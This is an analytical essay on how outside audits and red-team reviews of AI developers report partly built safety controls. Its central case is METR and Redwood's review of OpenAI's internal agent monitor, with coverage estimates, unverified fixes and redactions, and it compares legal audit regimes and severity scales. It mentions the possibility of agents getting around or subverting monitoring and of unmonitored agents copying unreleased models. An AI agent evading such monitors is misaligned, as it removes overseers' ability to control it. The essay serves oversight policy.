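That phrase covers everything from half-finished to complete work, so it is even vaguer than "partially achieved" in the UK framework. But METR follows it with a list of what happened to individual recommendations, so readers can judge for themselves whether the changes count as partial. For example, an earlier version of one test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI fixed the test and reran it on every model.

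Other verdicts express agreement with the company. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer wrote that he mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of a training mistake. Agreement is a reasonable verdict on an argument, but it is less useful for a control, because a reviewer can fully agree with a company's accurate description of a half-built monitor.

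### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI let two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, test the system it uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They set out mainly to estimate what share of agent activity the monitor covered and to learn whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

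The review doesn't fit neatly into the assurance levels. Its three-week length is typical of AAL-1, but its access to the code and settings went well beyond what AAL-1 requires. It was narrower than the Frontier Risk Report but examined monitoring in more depth than that report did at most of the companies.

The reviewers, METR and Redwood, found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

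The estimate of monitoring coverage is the closest thing in the public accounts to an implementation status. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* puts it at about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, applies the same range only to the agent traffic that went through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Cross gives 99.2%. Someone who read only CNA's article would probably apply the lower figures to Codex too.

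Both figures also refer to traffic that was "eligible" for monitoring. This is a weaker claim than saying the monitor examined the traffic, and much weaker than saying the monitor would have caught an agent doing harm.

### What a grade would have added or removed

If an auditor had graded OpenAI's monitor as it stood on 21 July against a requirement to cover all internal agent traffic, the result under a no-credit rule would have been "not met", whether true coverage was 75% or 94%. Under a proportional rule whose top band started at 85%, the estimate would have included values above and below that threshold, so the auditor would have had to choose a band. Under a conditional rule, the grade would have depended on what the ineligible agents could reach, which the coverage percentage doesn't show.

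In each case, a grade would omit information that the sentences include. Cross reports substantial uncertainty in both directions around the estimate, which a band such as "largely achieved" would not show. The band would also combine the Codex figure with the much less certain figure for other traffic.

A grade would have added a criterion, though, because an auditor can't write "not met" without saying what the company had to meet. A reviewer can report "several vulnerabilities" without saying how many would be acceptable. METR did set a demanding standard for the system, which had to "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents, as quoted in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). Under a strict reading of that standard, a monitor that agents could in principle get around would fail, even if it caught every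 ordinary mistake. Readers have to infer this from the published sentences, which don't state it.

A grading scheme would also have required a decision about how to count the repairs to the OpenAI vulnerabilities. CMMC requires a closeout assessment to confirm repairs, so under its rule the vulnerabilities would have counted as open when METR and Redwood published. Their accurate status is "reported as fixed, not verified", which a scale with only "met", "partly met" and "not met" doesn't include.

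### Who approves what reviewers publish

OpenAI says that it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". The terms of individual reviews have varied:

| Review | OpenAI's power over the text | What reviewers could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the GPT-5.6 Sol model, published June 2026 | Its communications and legal team had to review and approve the post | That the approval was required |
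| Investigation of the Hugging Face hacking incident, published August 2026 | It could redact information | Whether undisclosed redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| Review of internal monitoring, published October 2026 | It could redact sensitive information | That the right existed, but not what OpenAI had redacted |

METR (2026) disclosed the first of these arrangements in a note at the top of its post. In August it went further, stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the post noted. This statement appears in beSpacific's repost, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the October summary, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, but they told readers they expected greater transparency in future. The order of publication doesn't show that OpenAI's terms got stricter,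 because work on the October summary began in July.

Companies have good reasons to want some control. One is the risk of helping attackers, and The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the reviewers never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

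But checking a text for secrets is different from approving it. A security engineer can remove details that would help an attacker without changing the verdict. If a communications team has to approve the text, it could object to the verdict, and readers would have no way to know whether it had. A company can also influence a review without editing it, since reviewers who want access again may soften a sentence before anyone asks. Reviewers can partly address these problems with little effort by stating, as METR did in August, whether the missing material would have changed their conclusion, though readers still have to trust their judgement.

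### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has partnered with Accenture on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company over a long period. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can also follow the decisions behind a model's release, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

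Rein and Kaufman examined a system as it stood on one date. An evaluator who stayed for a year could see whether the number of monitored agents rose or fell, whether staff answered alerts at night, and whether repairs lasted. This evidence of operating effectiveness is the main advantage of a longer stay when a control is half-built, and a three-week visit can rarely provide it.

It is less clear whether the public would see any of it. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive and that both companies plan to work with others. Without a shared format, two evaluators could watch the same monitor, and one might report a percentage while the other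 reported that the company was making good progress.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

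Direct payment meets the letter's standard as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture's other business with Anthropic, which includes promoting its tools, seems harder to reconcile with the letter. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic was in talks for METR to join the programme using METR's own funding. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An organisation with no ties to the industry may be hard to find among the few dozen that do this work.

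### How an omission changes the status

A published sentence can be true and still lead readers to the wrong status. Here are four invented findings about the monitor, each with a sentence that might survive editing:

| What the reviewer found | What readers see | Status they are likely to infer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 agents covered, but none of the 20 with access to sensitive systems | "The monitor covers 80% of agents" | Mostly in place |
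| All 30 agents examined were covered; the company kept the other 70 out of scope | "We found no unmonitored agents" | Fully in place |
| 20 agents uncovered; the company says it has since connected them | "The company has addressed the gap" | Fully in place |
| Two gaps, one of which the company redacted | "We found one gap, in night-time staffing" | In place, with a minor fault |

In the last case, the reviewer would have to reword the finding to fit the redaction, which an honest reviewer should refuse to do. The other three can happen without anyone being dishonest. Limits on a review's scope can also go unmentioned without a company's edit. In March, METR wrote that its researcher had tested "a subset" of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. A few months later, its progress report described the same exercise as a test of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents,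 without the word "subset".

Brundage and colleagues call the error in the second row "portfolio blindness", where an audit establishes that one system is well controlled but leaves a riskier one unexamined. They recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Companies could publish a redacted version, while boards and in some cases regulators would receive the full text. A regulator with the full text could then at least check whether the public version gave a fair impression.

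Leaving out the date of a test can also make a company look worse than it is. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while the reviewers were testing the July version, and the public summary came out more than two months after the exercise ended. The system's coverage may have been much higher by then, but a reader who saw "75% to 94%" in an October headline, without the test date, would take it as current. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching explicit assumptions to every finding and withdrawing the finding automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

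## What must audits required by law say about a duty that is partly met?

METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's agreement on what they could publish about its monitor. Lawmakers have begun to set some rules for audit reports in advance. Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and its law lists what the auditor's report must contain.

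Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Starting in 2028, the act requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A promise to monitor all internal agents would therefore belong in the framework, and an auditor would have to check it.

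### What an Illinois audit report has to contain

The Act doesn't give auditors a grading scale. It asks for an overall judgement, a list of the more important breaches and an assessment of internal controls. For the company that promised to monitor all 100 of its agents but monitors only 80, a report might include the following:

| Part of the report | What the Act requires | What the auditor might write |
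|---|---|---|
| Overall compliance | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" | Yes, apart from the deviation below |
| Deviations | Any "material deviations", with an explanation, the rationale and any recommendations | 20 agents run without the monitor because teams can launch them unconnected; block such launches |
| Internal controls | A detailed assessment, including whether senior staff have been given responsibility and power | The head of security can't stop another team's agents |
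| Method | How the auditor worked and what kind of information they saw | Compared the list of running agents with the monitor's logs for one month |

The report must also name the people who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

The overall judgement is close to a yes or no, but the word "substantially" lets an auditor answer yes despite some faults. The Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". One auditor could decide that monitoring 80 agents out of 100 is substantial compliance, while another could decide it isn't because the other 20 can reach the company's unreleased models. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may help with method, but none of them sets a limit on unmonitored agents.

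An auditor could also report substantial compliance and a material deviation together. The Act lists them separately and doesn't say that one rules out the other. Reporting both would fairly describe a company that meets most of its duties but has one serious gap. Readers who saw only the finding of substantial compliance would miss the gap.

If the auditor considers the gap immaterial, the Act doesn't require them to list it as a deviation. The gap might still appear in the assessment of internal controls, but the Act's only example there is the role of senior personnel. An auditor could reasonably take "internal controls" to mean the management arrangements for compliance, and never discuss the monitor.

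The audit also covers only one section of the Act. That section includes the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and the regular summaries of internal risks that companies send to the state. It doesn't include the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, so a company could get a clean audit report in a year when it failed to report such an incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as an annual audit of developers' compliance, which could suggest that it covers the whole Act.

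### What happens after the auditor finds a gap

The state can penalise a company for failing to comply with its own framework, and the word "substantially" doesn't appear in that part of the Act. An auditor could therefore find the company with 20 unmonitored agents substantially compliant, and the state could still penalise it. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

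The auditor may recommend improvements, but the Act sets no deadline for closing a gap, whereas CMMC allows 180 days. An AI developer in Illinois could still have the same 20 agents unmonitored at the next audit a year later. The attorney general could treat this as a repeated violation, which gives the company some reason to close the gap sooner.

A company could also remove the gap by narrowing its promise to exclude the 20 agents. The next auditor may then find full compliance even though the company hasn't connected any of them. The company would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but somebody outside the company would still have to notice the change and object.

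### Who sees the Illinois report

The auditor has the right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

The company then has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act doesn't clearly entitle the officials to an unredacted report, but it exempts any they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators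 evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes.

This is weaker than the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues recommend, in which regulators would in some cases receive the full text. If the auditor writes that the 20 unmonitored agents can all reach the storage for unreleased models, the company could redact that sentence by arguing that it would help an attacker. The public and the state would then read that 20 agents lack a monitor, but not that those agents can reach unreleased models, which is what makes the gap serious.

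The Act does give readers some protection. The company must describe the kind of information it redacted and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. By contrast, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions in their October summary of OpenAI's monitoring. The Act also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how far it has implemented its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that called the monitor "fully implemented" would be hard to defend if the auditor had just reported 20 unmonitored agents.

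### California, New York and Washington

Illinois took most of its law from a template that California and New York already used, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois added the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no counterpart in either state's law.

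The template is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but not to hire anyone to check that they do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act also imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties without requiring an annual audit. Neither state therefore requires an audit report that would have to mention a partly met duty.

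California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit. Approved organizations must report to the state every year on their own methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at any company.

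A voluntary audit could still matter in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case. The bill doesn't mention the audit's result here, so a company with a half-built monitor could cite even a critical audit, although the other side would presumably ask to see the report.

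The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without joining a state register. Auditors must avoid interests that could impair their independence, and must give the company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law's rules. This statement is about how the auditor worked, so it could be true whether the report finds every control in place or none. CIO Dive notes that companies can already seek independent testing if they want it.

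The main commitment at the federal level is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which executives of six AI companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. These terms leave open the criteria, the form of the conclusion, and who would read it. A company could keep the pledge by hiring an evaluator who tests its models but never asks how many of its agents have a monitor.

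A federal law could replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or at least as strict. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still working through similar questions.

### Reviews of a company's own promises

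Companies can commission outside checks even when no law requires them. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own framework. The review would not assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company could pass by following a weak one. When the paper was written, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

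The simplest of the three methods Homewood and colleagues describe is to grade each promise as the company wrote it. The reviewer could use pass or fail, or a scale of "compliant", "partially-compliant" and "noncompliant". On the three-grade scale, a company that promised to monitor all 100 of its agents would be partially compliant whether it monitored 80 of them or five. The reviewer could instead state how confident they are that the company complies, but Homewood and colleagues note that this is uncommon. It would also be easy to misread, since "fairly confident" might mean good evidence of a small gap or weak evidence of full compliance.

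Another method is to turn each promise into specific controls and check whether each one is in place, yes or no. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a promise to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after the model's release. They split it into five controls, including naming two staff to oversee the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each release. A company that has four of the five has partly met its promise, and the reviewer can say which control is missing.

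However, they suggest testing a random set of controls for each promise. If one of a promise's five controls is missing, a reviewer who tests two has a 40% chance of finding the gap, and a reviewer who tests three has a 60% chance. A partly met promise could therefore look fully met in a report that doesn't say how many controls the reviewer tested. Testing all five would solve this but cost more.

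The last method uses five levels of maturity, from "reactive" to "optimized". The company sets a target level for each process, often the third, and complies if it reaches the target. If the target is level three, a process at level two is noncompliant even though it is documented and repeatable, but a reader who sees the level will know that the company has made a start. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company must define several levels when only one determines whether it complies.

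The public might not see any of these results. In the least demanding version, the company announces only that a review took place. In the middle version, it publishes the overall result and shares a summary privately with customers, industry bodies and government. The company publishes the summary only in the most thorough version.

They also suggest that companies decide in advance which failures would delay a model's training or release, which would give "partially-compliant" a practical meaning. For example, a company could agree not to release a new model until every agent with sensitive access has a monitor. But they let the company choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with, so a company in a hurry could dispute the finding and go ahead.

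### When a promise is too vague to break

All of these methods require a commitment that a company can fail to keep. Homewood and colleagues warn that some commitments are so vague that they cover a wide range of behaviour. One of their examples is Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could meet this commitment without ever asking an outside expert.

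The same problem would affect the monitor. Here are three ways a company might promise it:

| The promise | Finding if 80 of 100 agents have the monitor |
|---|---|
| "We may monitor internal agents" | Compliant, as it would be with no monitor |
| "We monitor internal agents where appropriate" | Compliant, unless the reviewer can show that the other 20 needed it |
| "Every internal agent has a monitor from the moment it starts" | Partially compliant: 20 agents are missing |

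Only the last promise makes the gap easy to find. The company that made it gets the worst result, although all three have the same monitor. This gives companies a reason to write vague promises, and the Illinois penalty for breaking one's own framework could strengthen that reason. The Act lists topics that the framework must address, but it sets no minimum coverage for monitoring and no limit on how late an alert can be.

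Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with "if-then" commitments, which state what the company will do under given conditions. They also suggest that reviewers flag promises that need clearer definitions, or report that they can't determine whether the company complies. Reporting that they can't determine compliance would be more useful to readers than "compliant", because it would show that the company had promised too little for anyone to check.

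### Two models already in use

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion, and both can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

An auditor can give "positive with comments" for a duty only if the platform has complied with it and any recommended improvements are too small to change that conclusion. A platform that has met only part of a duty gets "negative" for that duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one failure gets the same overall result as a platform with twenty. Readers have to read the individual conclusions to tell them apart.

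Whether an auditor can accept a measure with a few gaps still depends on how the duty is worded. An auditor could do so under some of the Act's duties, which require only "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but not under a duty to monitor every agent.

The EU rules are stricter than the Illinois ones about what must happen when the opinion isn't positive. The auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify doing something else. It can remove confidential material from the published report, but it must send the complete version to the regulators.

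The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), carries out audits itself. In November 2024 it published the combined results of its audits of companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, such as software that screens job applicants. The ICO's audits normally rate assurance as "high", "reasonable", "limited" or "very limited". "Reasonable" means there is some scope for improvement, and "limited" means there is considerable scope. These ratings reflect how confident the ICO is that the company's arrangements deliver compliance, so they judge the company, unlike the AI Assurance Levels.

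The ICO made almost 300 recommendations to the recruitment companies, which accepted or partially accepted all of them. It didn't name the companies in the published results, so a customer couldn't find out how a particular supplier had done. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act, and a partly accepted recommendation may leave part of the problem unfixed even after the company does everything it agreed to.

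### The monitor under each approach

Suppose again that the company promised to monitor all 100 agents and monitors 80. No auditor has applied these approaches to such a case, so the results below are our best reading of the rules:

| Approach | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | A material deviation, possibly alongside substantial compliance | The auditor's view of how much the 20 agents matter |
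| Compliance review, promise graded directly | Partially compliant | Vaguer wording in the framework |
| Compliance review, list of controls | "No" for coverage, "yes" for any part that is complete | Which controls the reviewer tests |
| EU-style opinion | Negative | A duty that requires only reasonable coverage |
| ICO-style rating | Reasonable or limited | The auditor's view of how much improvement is needed |

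If the company then connected 19 of the last 20 agents, the EU-style opinion would still be negative and the direct grade would still be "partially compliant", but an ICO-style rating might rise. In Illinois, the auditor might decide that one unmonitored agent was no longer a material deviation and leave it out of the list. Leaving it out would be sensible if the agent only formatted documents, but not if it could copy the company's most capable model.

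## Does the grade say how serious the gap is?

An auditor in Illinois who leaves one unmonitored agent off the list of material deviations is judging how much harm that agent could do. A control's implementation status doesn't show how much harm a gap could do, so auditors in several fields grade severity on a separate scale.

Two companies could each run 100 internal agents and monitor 90 of them. At the first, the ten unmonitored agents have few permissions and are used to format documents and answer questions about the staff handbook. At the second, the ten unmonitored agents have the widest permissions in the company and can copy unreleased models, change other agents' code and delete backups. Both companies have 90% coverage, but the first risks some spoiled documents, while the second could lose its most valuable model without anyone noticing.

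Severity can also change while status stays the same. If an engineer at the first company gives one of the ten agents access to the model storage, coverage stays at 90%, but the gap becomes much more serious.

### Likelihood and size of the loss

The PCAOB has auditors of financial controls judge severity by two things: whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error in the accounts, and how large that error could be. There are three classes:

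| Class | Threshold | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control does not allow staff to prevent or detect errors in time | Tells management in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Tells the board's audit committee in writing |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material error in time | Tells management and the audit committee in writing, and gives an adverse opinion on the company's controls |

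An error is material, roughly, if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. "Reasonable possibility" is a fairly low bar, because it covers events that accountants would call either "reasonably possible" or "probable". The auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on the likelihood. A company can therefore get an adverse opinion on its controls in a year when its accounts contain no material error.

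Financial auditors judge likelihood by factors such as how exposed an asset is to loss or fraud, and size by the sums exposed and the volume of transactions. An auditor of the two AI companies could use similar facts, such as what the ten agents can reach and how many actions they take. But financial auditors often have an upper limit on size, because a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the recorded amount, while nothing similar limits the damage from a stolen model.

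Auditors using this standard don't have to search for anything less severe than a material weakness, and the PCAOB tells them not to report that they noted no lesser deficiencies. An AI audit that followed the same rules might never mention the ten handbook agents, and that omission wouldn't be evidence that the monitor covers everything.

### How small gaps combine

Suppose any team at the first company can also widen an agent's permissions without asking the security staff. Neither fault looks serious alone, because the unmonitored agents can't do much and the monitor covers every agent that currently has wide permissions. But together they let someone give wide permissions to an agent whose actions aren't monitored.

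The PCAOB requires auditors to consider combinations like this. Several deficiencies that affect the same account make an error more likely, and can add up to a material weakness even if none is that severe on its own. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of an account might be an asset such as the storage for unreleased models. The auditor would then group together every fault that affects the storage, whichever team or policy it belongs to.

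The certification standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 combines faults differently. It sets rules for firms that certify management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage something such as quality or information security. A "nonconformity" is a failure to meet a requirement. Several minor nonconformities can count as a major one if they concern the same requirement or issue and could show a systemic failure. If ten teams each forgot to connect one agent, a certifier could treat the ten lapses as evidence that the launch process doesn't work.

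An audit of an AI developer would need to group faults both by requirement and by asset. An auditor who grouped them only by requirement could miss the danger at the first company, because monitoring and permissions would probably come under separate requirements. Grouping them only by asset could hide a launch process that fails everywhere but has so far affected only harmless agents.

### What a compensating control changes

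A compensating control can make a gap less serious without closing it. The PCAOB has auditors consider such controls when deciding whether a deficiency is a material weakness, but a control mitigates the deficiency only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material. The original deficiency stays on the record. Under CMMC, by contrast, an approved alternative changes the requirement's grade to "met", so the score doesn't show that anything was missing.

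Suppose the second company's storage system stops any agent from copying a model unless two engineers approve. If the block works, it makes theft through the ten unmonitored agents much less likely. It doesn't stop them from deleting backups, so the auditor would have to judge the severity of that risk separately. A weekly review of network traffic would be much weaker protection against theft, since staff might discover on Friday that an agent had copied a model on Monday.

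The auditor also needs to know whether the two controls can fail together. The PCAOB's list of factors that affect likelihood includes the relationship between controls, such as whether they depend on each other. If the monitor and the copying block both rely on the same list of agents, neither will cover an agent missing from that list.

### Major and minor nonconformities

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. One example of a major nonconformity is "significant doubt that effective process control is in place". Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected a major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. For a minor one, it only has to review and accept the client's plan for doing so.

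A company can therefore get a certificate while still failing to meet a requirement. *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity*, from European Accreditation, the association of European bodies that check certifiers, describes a dispute about this from March 2018. A client couldn't show that its management review had covered two topics required by the quality standard ISO 9001. The certifier called this minor because the client could show that its quality department had handled both topics. The client added the topics to its template for the following year's review, and the certifier issued the certificate before anyone had used the new template.

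RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, raised this case with European Accreditation. It argued that a certifier shouldn't declare that a client conforms when its own audit has shown otherwise, and that any failure to meet a requirement should stay open until the client has proved the fix. European Accreditation defended the two classes. It replied that the class a failure belongs in depends on the context, and that even organisations of similar size in the same business may intend different results.

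That flexibility could cause problems in audits of AI developers. One company might intend that no agent ever acts unobserved, while another intends only to "reduce incidents". Ten unmonitored agents could then be a major nonconformity at the first company and a minor one at the second, so the more ambitious company would again get the worse grade.

The ISO classes also measure something slightly different from the likelihood and size of harm. Ten unmonitored handbook agents could do little damage but might still justify a major nonconformity if they raise real doubt about how the company launches agents.

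### Severity and repair in separate columns

Security reviewers often record how serious a problem was and how far the client has fixed it as two separate facts. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, did this for a Meta system that runs AI features, such as message summaries, on WhatsApp messages that Meta itself is not supposed to be able to read. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. In April and May, the reviewers spent another five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes. Here are the results:

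| Severity | Unresolved | Partially resolved | Resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Readers need both columns to judge how serious the remaining gaps are. All eight unresolved findings are rated low or informational, but two of the four partially resolved ones are rated high.

One of those two is that the WhatsApp app couldn't confirm it was connecting to a machine under Meta's control. This matters because an attacker with physical access to a processor might be able to extract its secret keys. Meta began registering its machines and publishing a record of their certificates in an outside log. The reviewers said this still didn't fully establish where the processors came from or that nobody had tampered with them. Meta considered the protection sufficient for now and planned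 a complete fix in a later design.

The other is that outsiders couldn't rebuild the system's software from public code to check what was running. Meta made its software components easier to trace and moved part of the system to open-source code, but outsiders still couldn't rebuild all of it.

The label "partially resolved" conveys little of this. Its definition is "The issue persists but has been partially resolved", so readers have to turn to the paragraph on each finding. The report also keeps the original severity rating after a partial fix, so both findings are still marked "high". It doesn't separately rate the remaining problem, which might be nearly as dangerous as before or fairly harmless.

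The two columns aren't completely independent either. Another high-severity finding concerned weak checks on entries in the log of approved software. The reviewers marked it "resolved" because Meta had fixed what they called the most severe component, though they recommended further work. On a strict status scale, that fix would probably have counted as partial.

A summary can also leave out the severity of partly fixed issues. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm's own account of the review, gives the severity of the eight unresolved issues but not of the four that were partly fixed. It does discuss the processors and the public code as continuing challenges, but a reader who looked only at the counts could easily conclude that nothing serious was still open.

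Another firm, OpenZeppelin (2026), used the same format in a July 2026 audit of financial software. The client had resolved one of seven medium-severity issues and partially resolved two.

### Colour bands for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes furthest in putting numbers on severity. It grades many inspection findings by how much they increase the estimated frequency of an accident that damages the reactor's core, or of a large early release of radioactive material. The thresholds in NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) are yearly frequencies, so 10^-6 means one in a million per year:

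| Colour | Added frequency of core damage | Added frequency of a large early release | The plant's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10^-6 | Up to 10^-7 | Acceptable, with safety objectives fully met |
| White | Above 10^-6, up to 10^-5 | Above 10^-7, up to 10^-6 | Acceptable, with a minimal loss of safety margin |
| Yellow | Above 10^-5, up to 10^-4 | Above 10^-6, up to 10^-5 | Still acceptable, with a significant loss of safety margin |
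| Red | Above 10^-4 | Above 10^-5 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

Inspectors screen out the smallest problems as "minor" before they assign any colour. The plant must comply fully with its requirements whatever the colour.

The same fault can get different colours depending on how long it lasts. As a simplified example, suppose a broken pump adds 3 × 10^-5 to the yearly frequency of core damage while it is broken. Averaged over a year, one week of this adds about 6 × 10^-7, which is Green. A month adds 2.5 × 10^-6, which is White, and a full year is Yellow. An auditor who recorded only that ten agents lacked a monitor on the day of the audit would leave out how long they had lacked it.

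The grade also depends on which loss is considered. In a 2020 NRC table, an added frequency between 10^-6 and 10^-5 is White for core damage and Yellow for a large early release. An AI auditor would face a harder version of this choice, because the same gap might matter little for data loss but a great deal for model theft.

The colour also depends more on the fault that occurred than on the bad practice behind it. If a plant has no proper maintenance procedure and one pump breaks as a result, the NRC estimates the added risk from that pump. Applied to AI agents, this approach would probably put the ten handbook agents at Green or below, even if the launch process that missed them could later miss a far more dangerous agent.

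### Carrying the scales over to AI developers

No auditor appears to have graded the two companies' gap on all four scales, so these results are a best guess:

| Scale | Ten agents with few permissions | Ten agents with the widest permissions | What an AI auditor would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit classes | Deficiency | Material weakness | An agreed size of loss that counts as material |
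| ISO classes | Minor, or major if the launch process is failing | Major | Comparable statements of intended results |
| Security review | Low or informational | High | Shared definitions of severity for agents' actions |
| Nuclear colours | Minor or Green | Anything from White to Red | A normal accident frequency and a way to calculate the increase |

The nuclear numbers are the hardest to apply to AI. The NRC uses a model of the plant to estimate how much a gap raises risk above the plant's normal level. AI developers have few accidents to learn from and no accepted model of how one unfolds. One expert might estimate that a gap adds a one in 1,000 chance per year of an AI model being stolen, while another might estimate one in 100,000. Under the NRC's thresholds for core damage, the first estimate would be Red and the second White.

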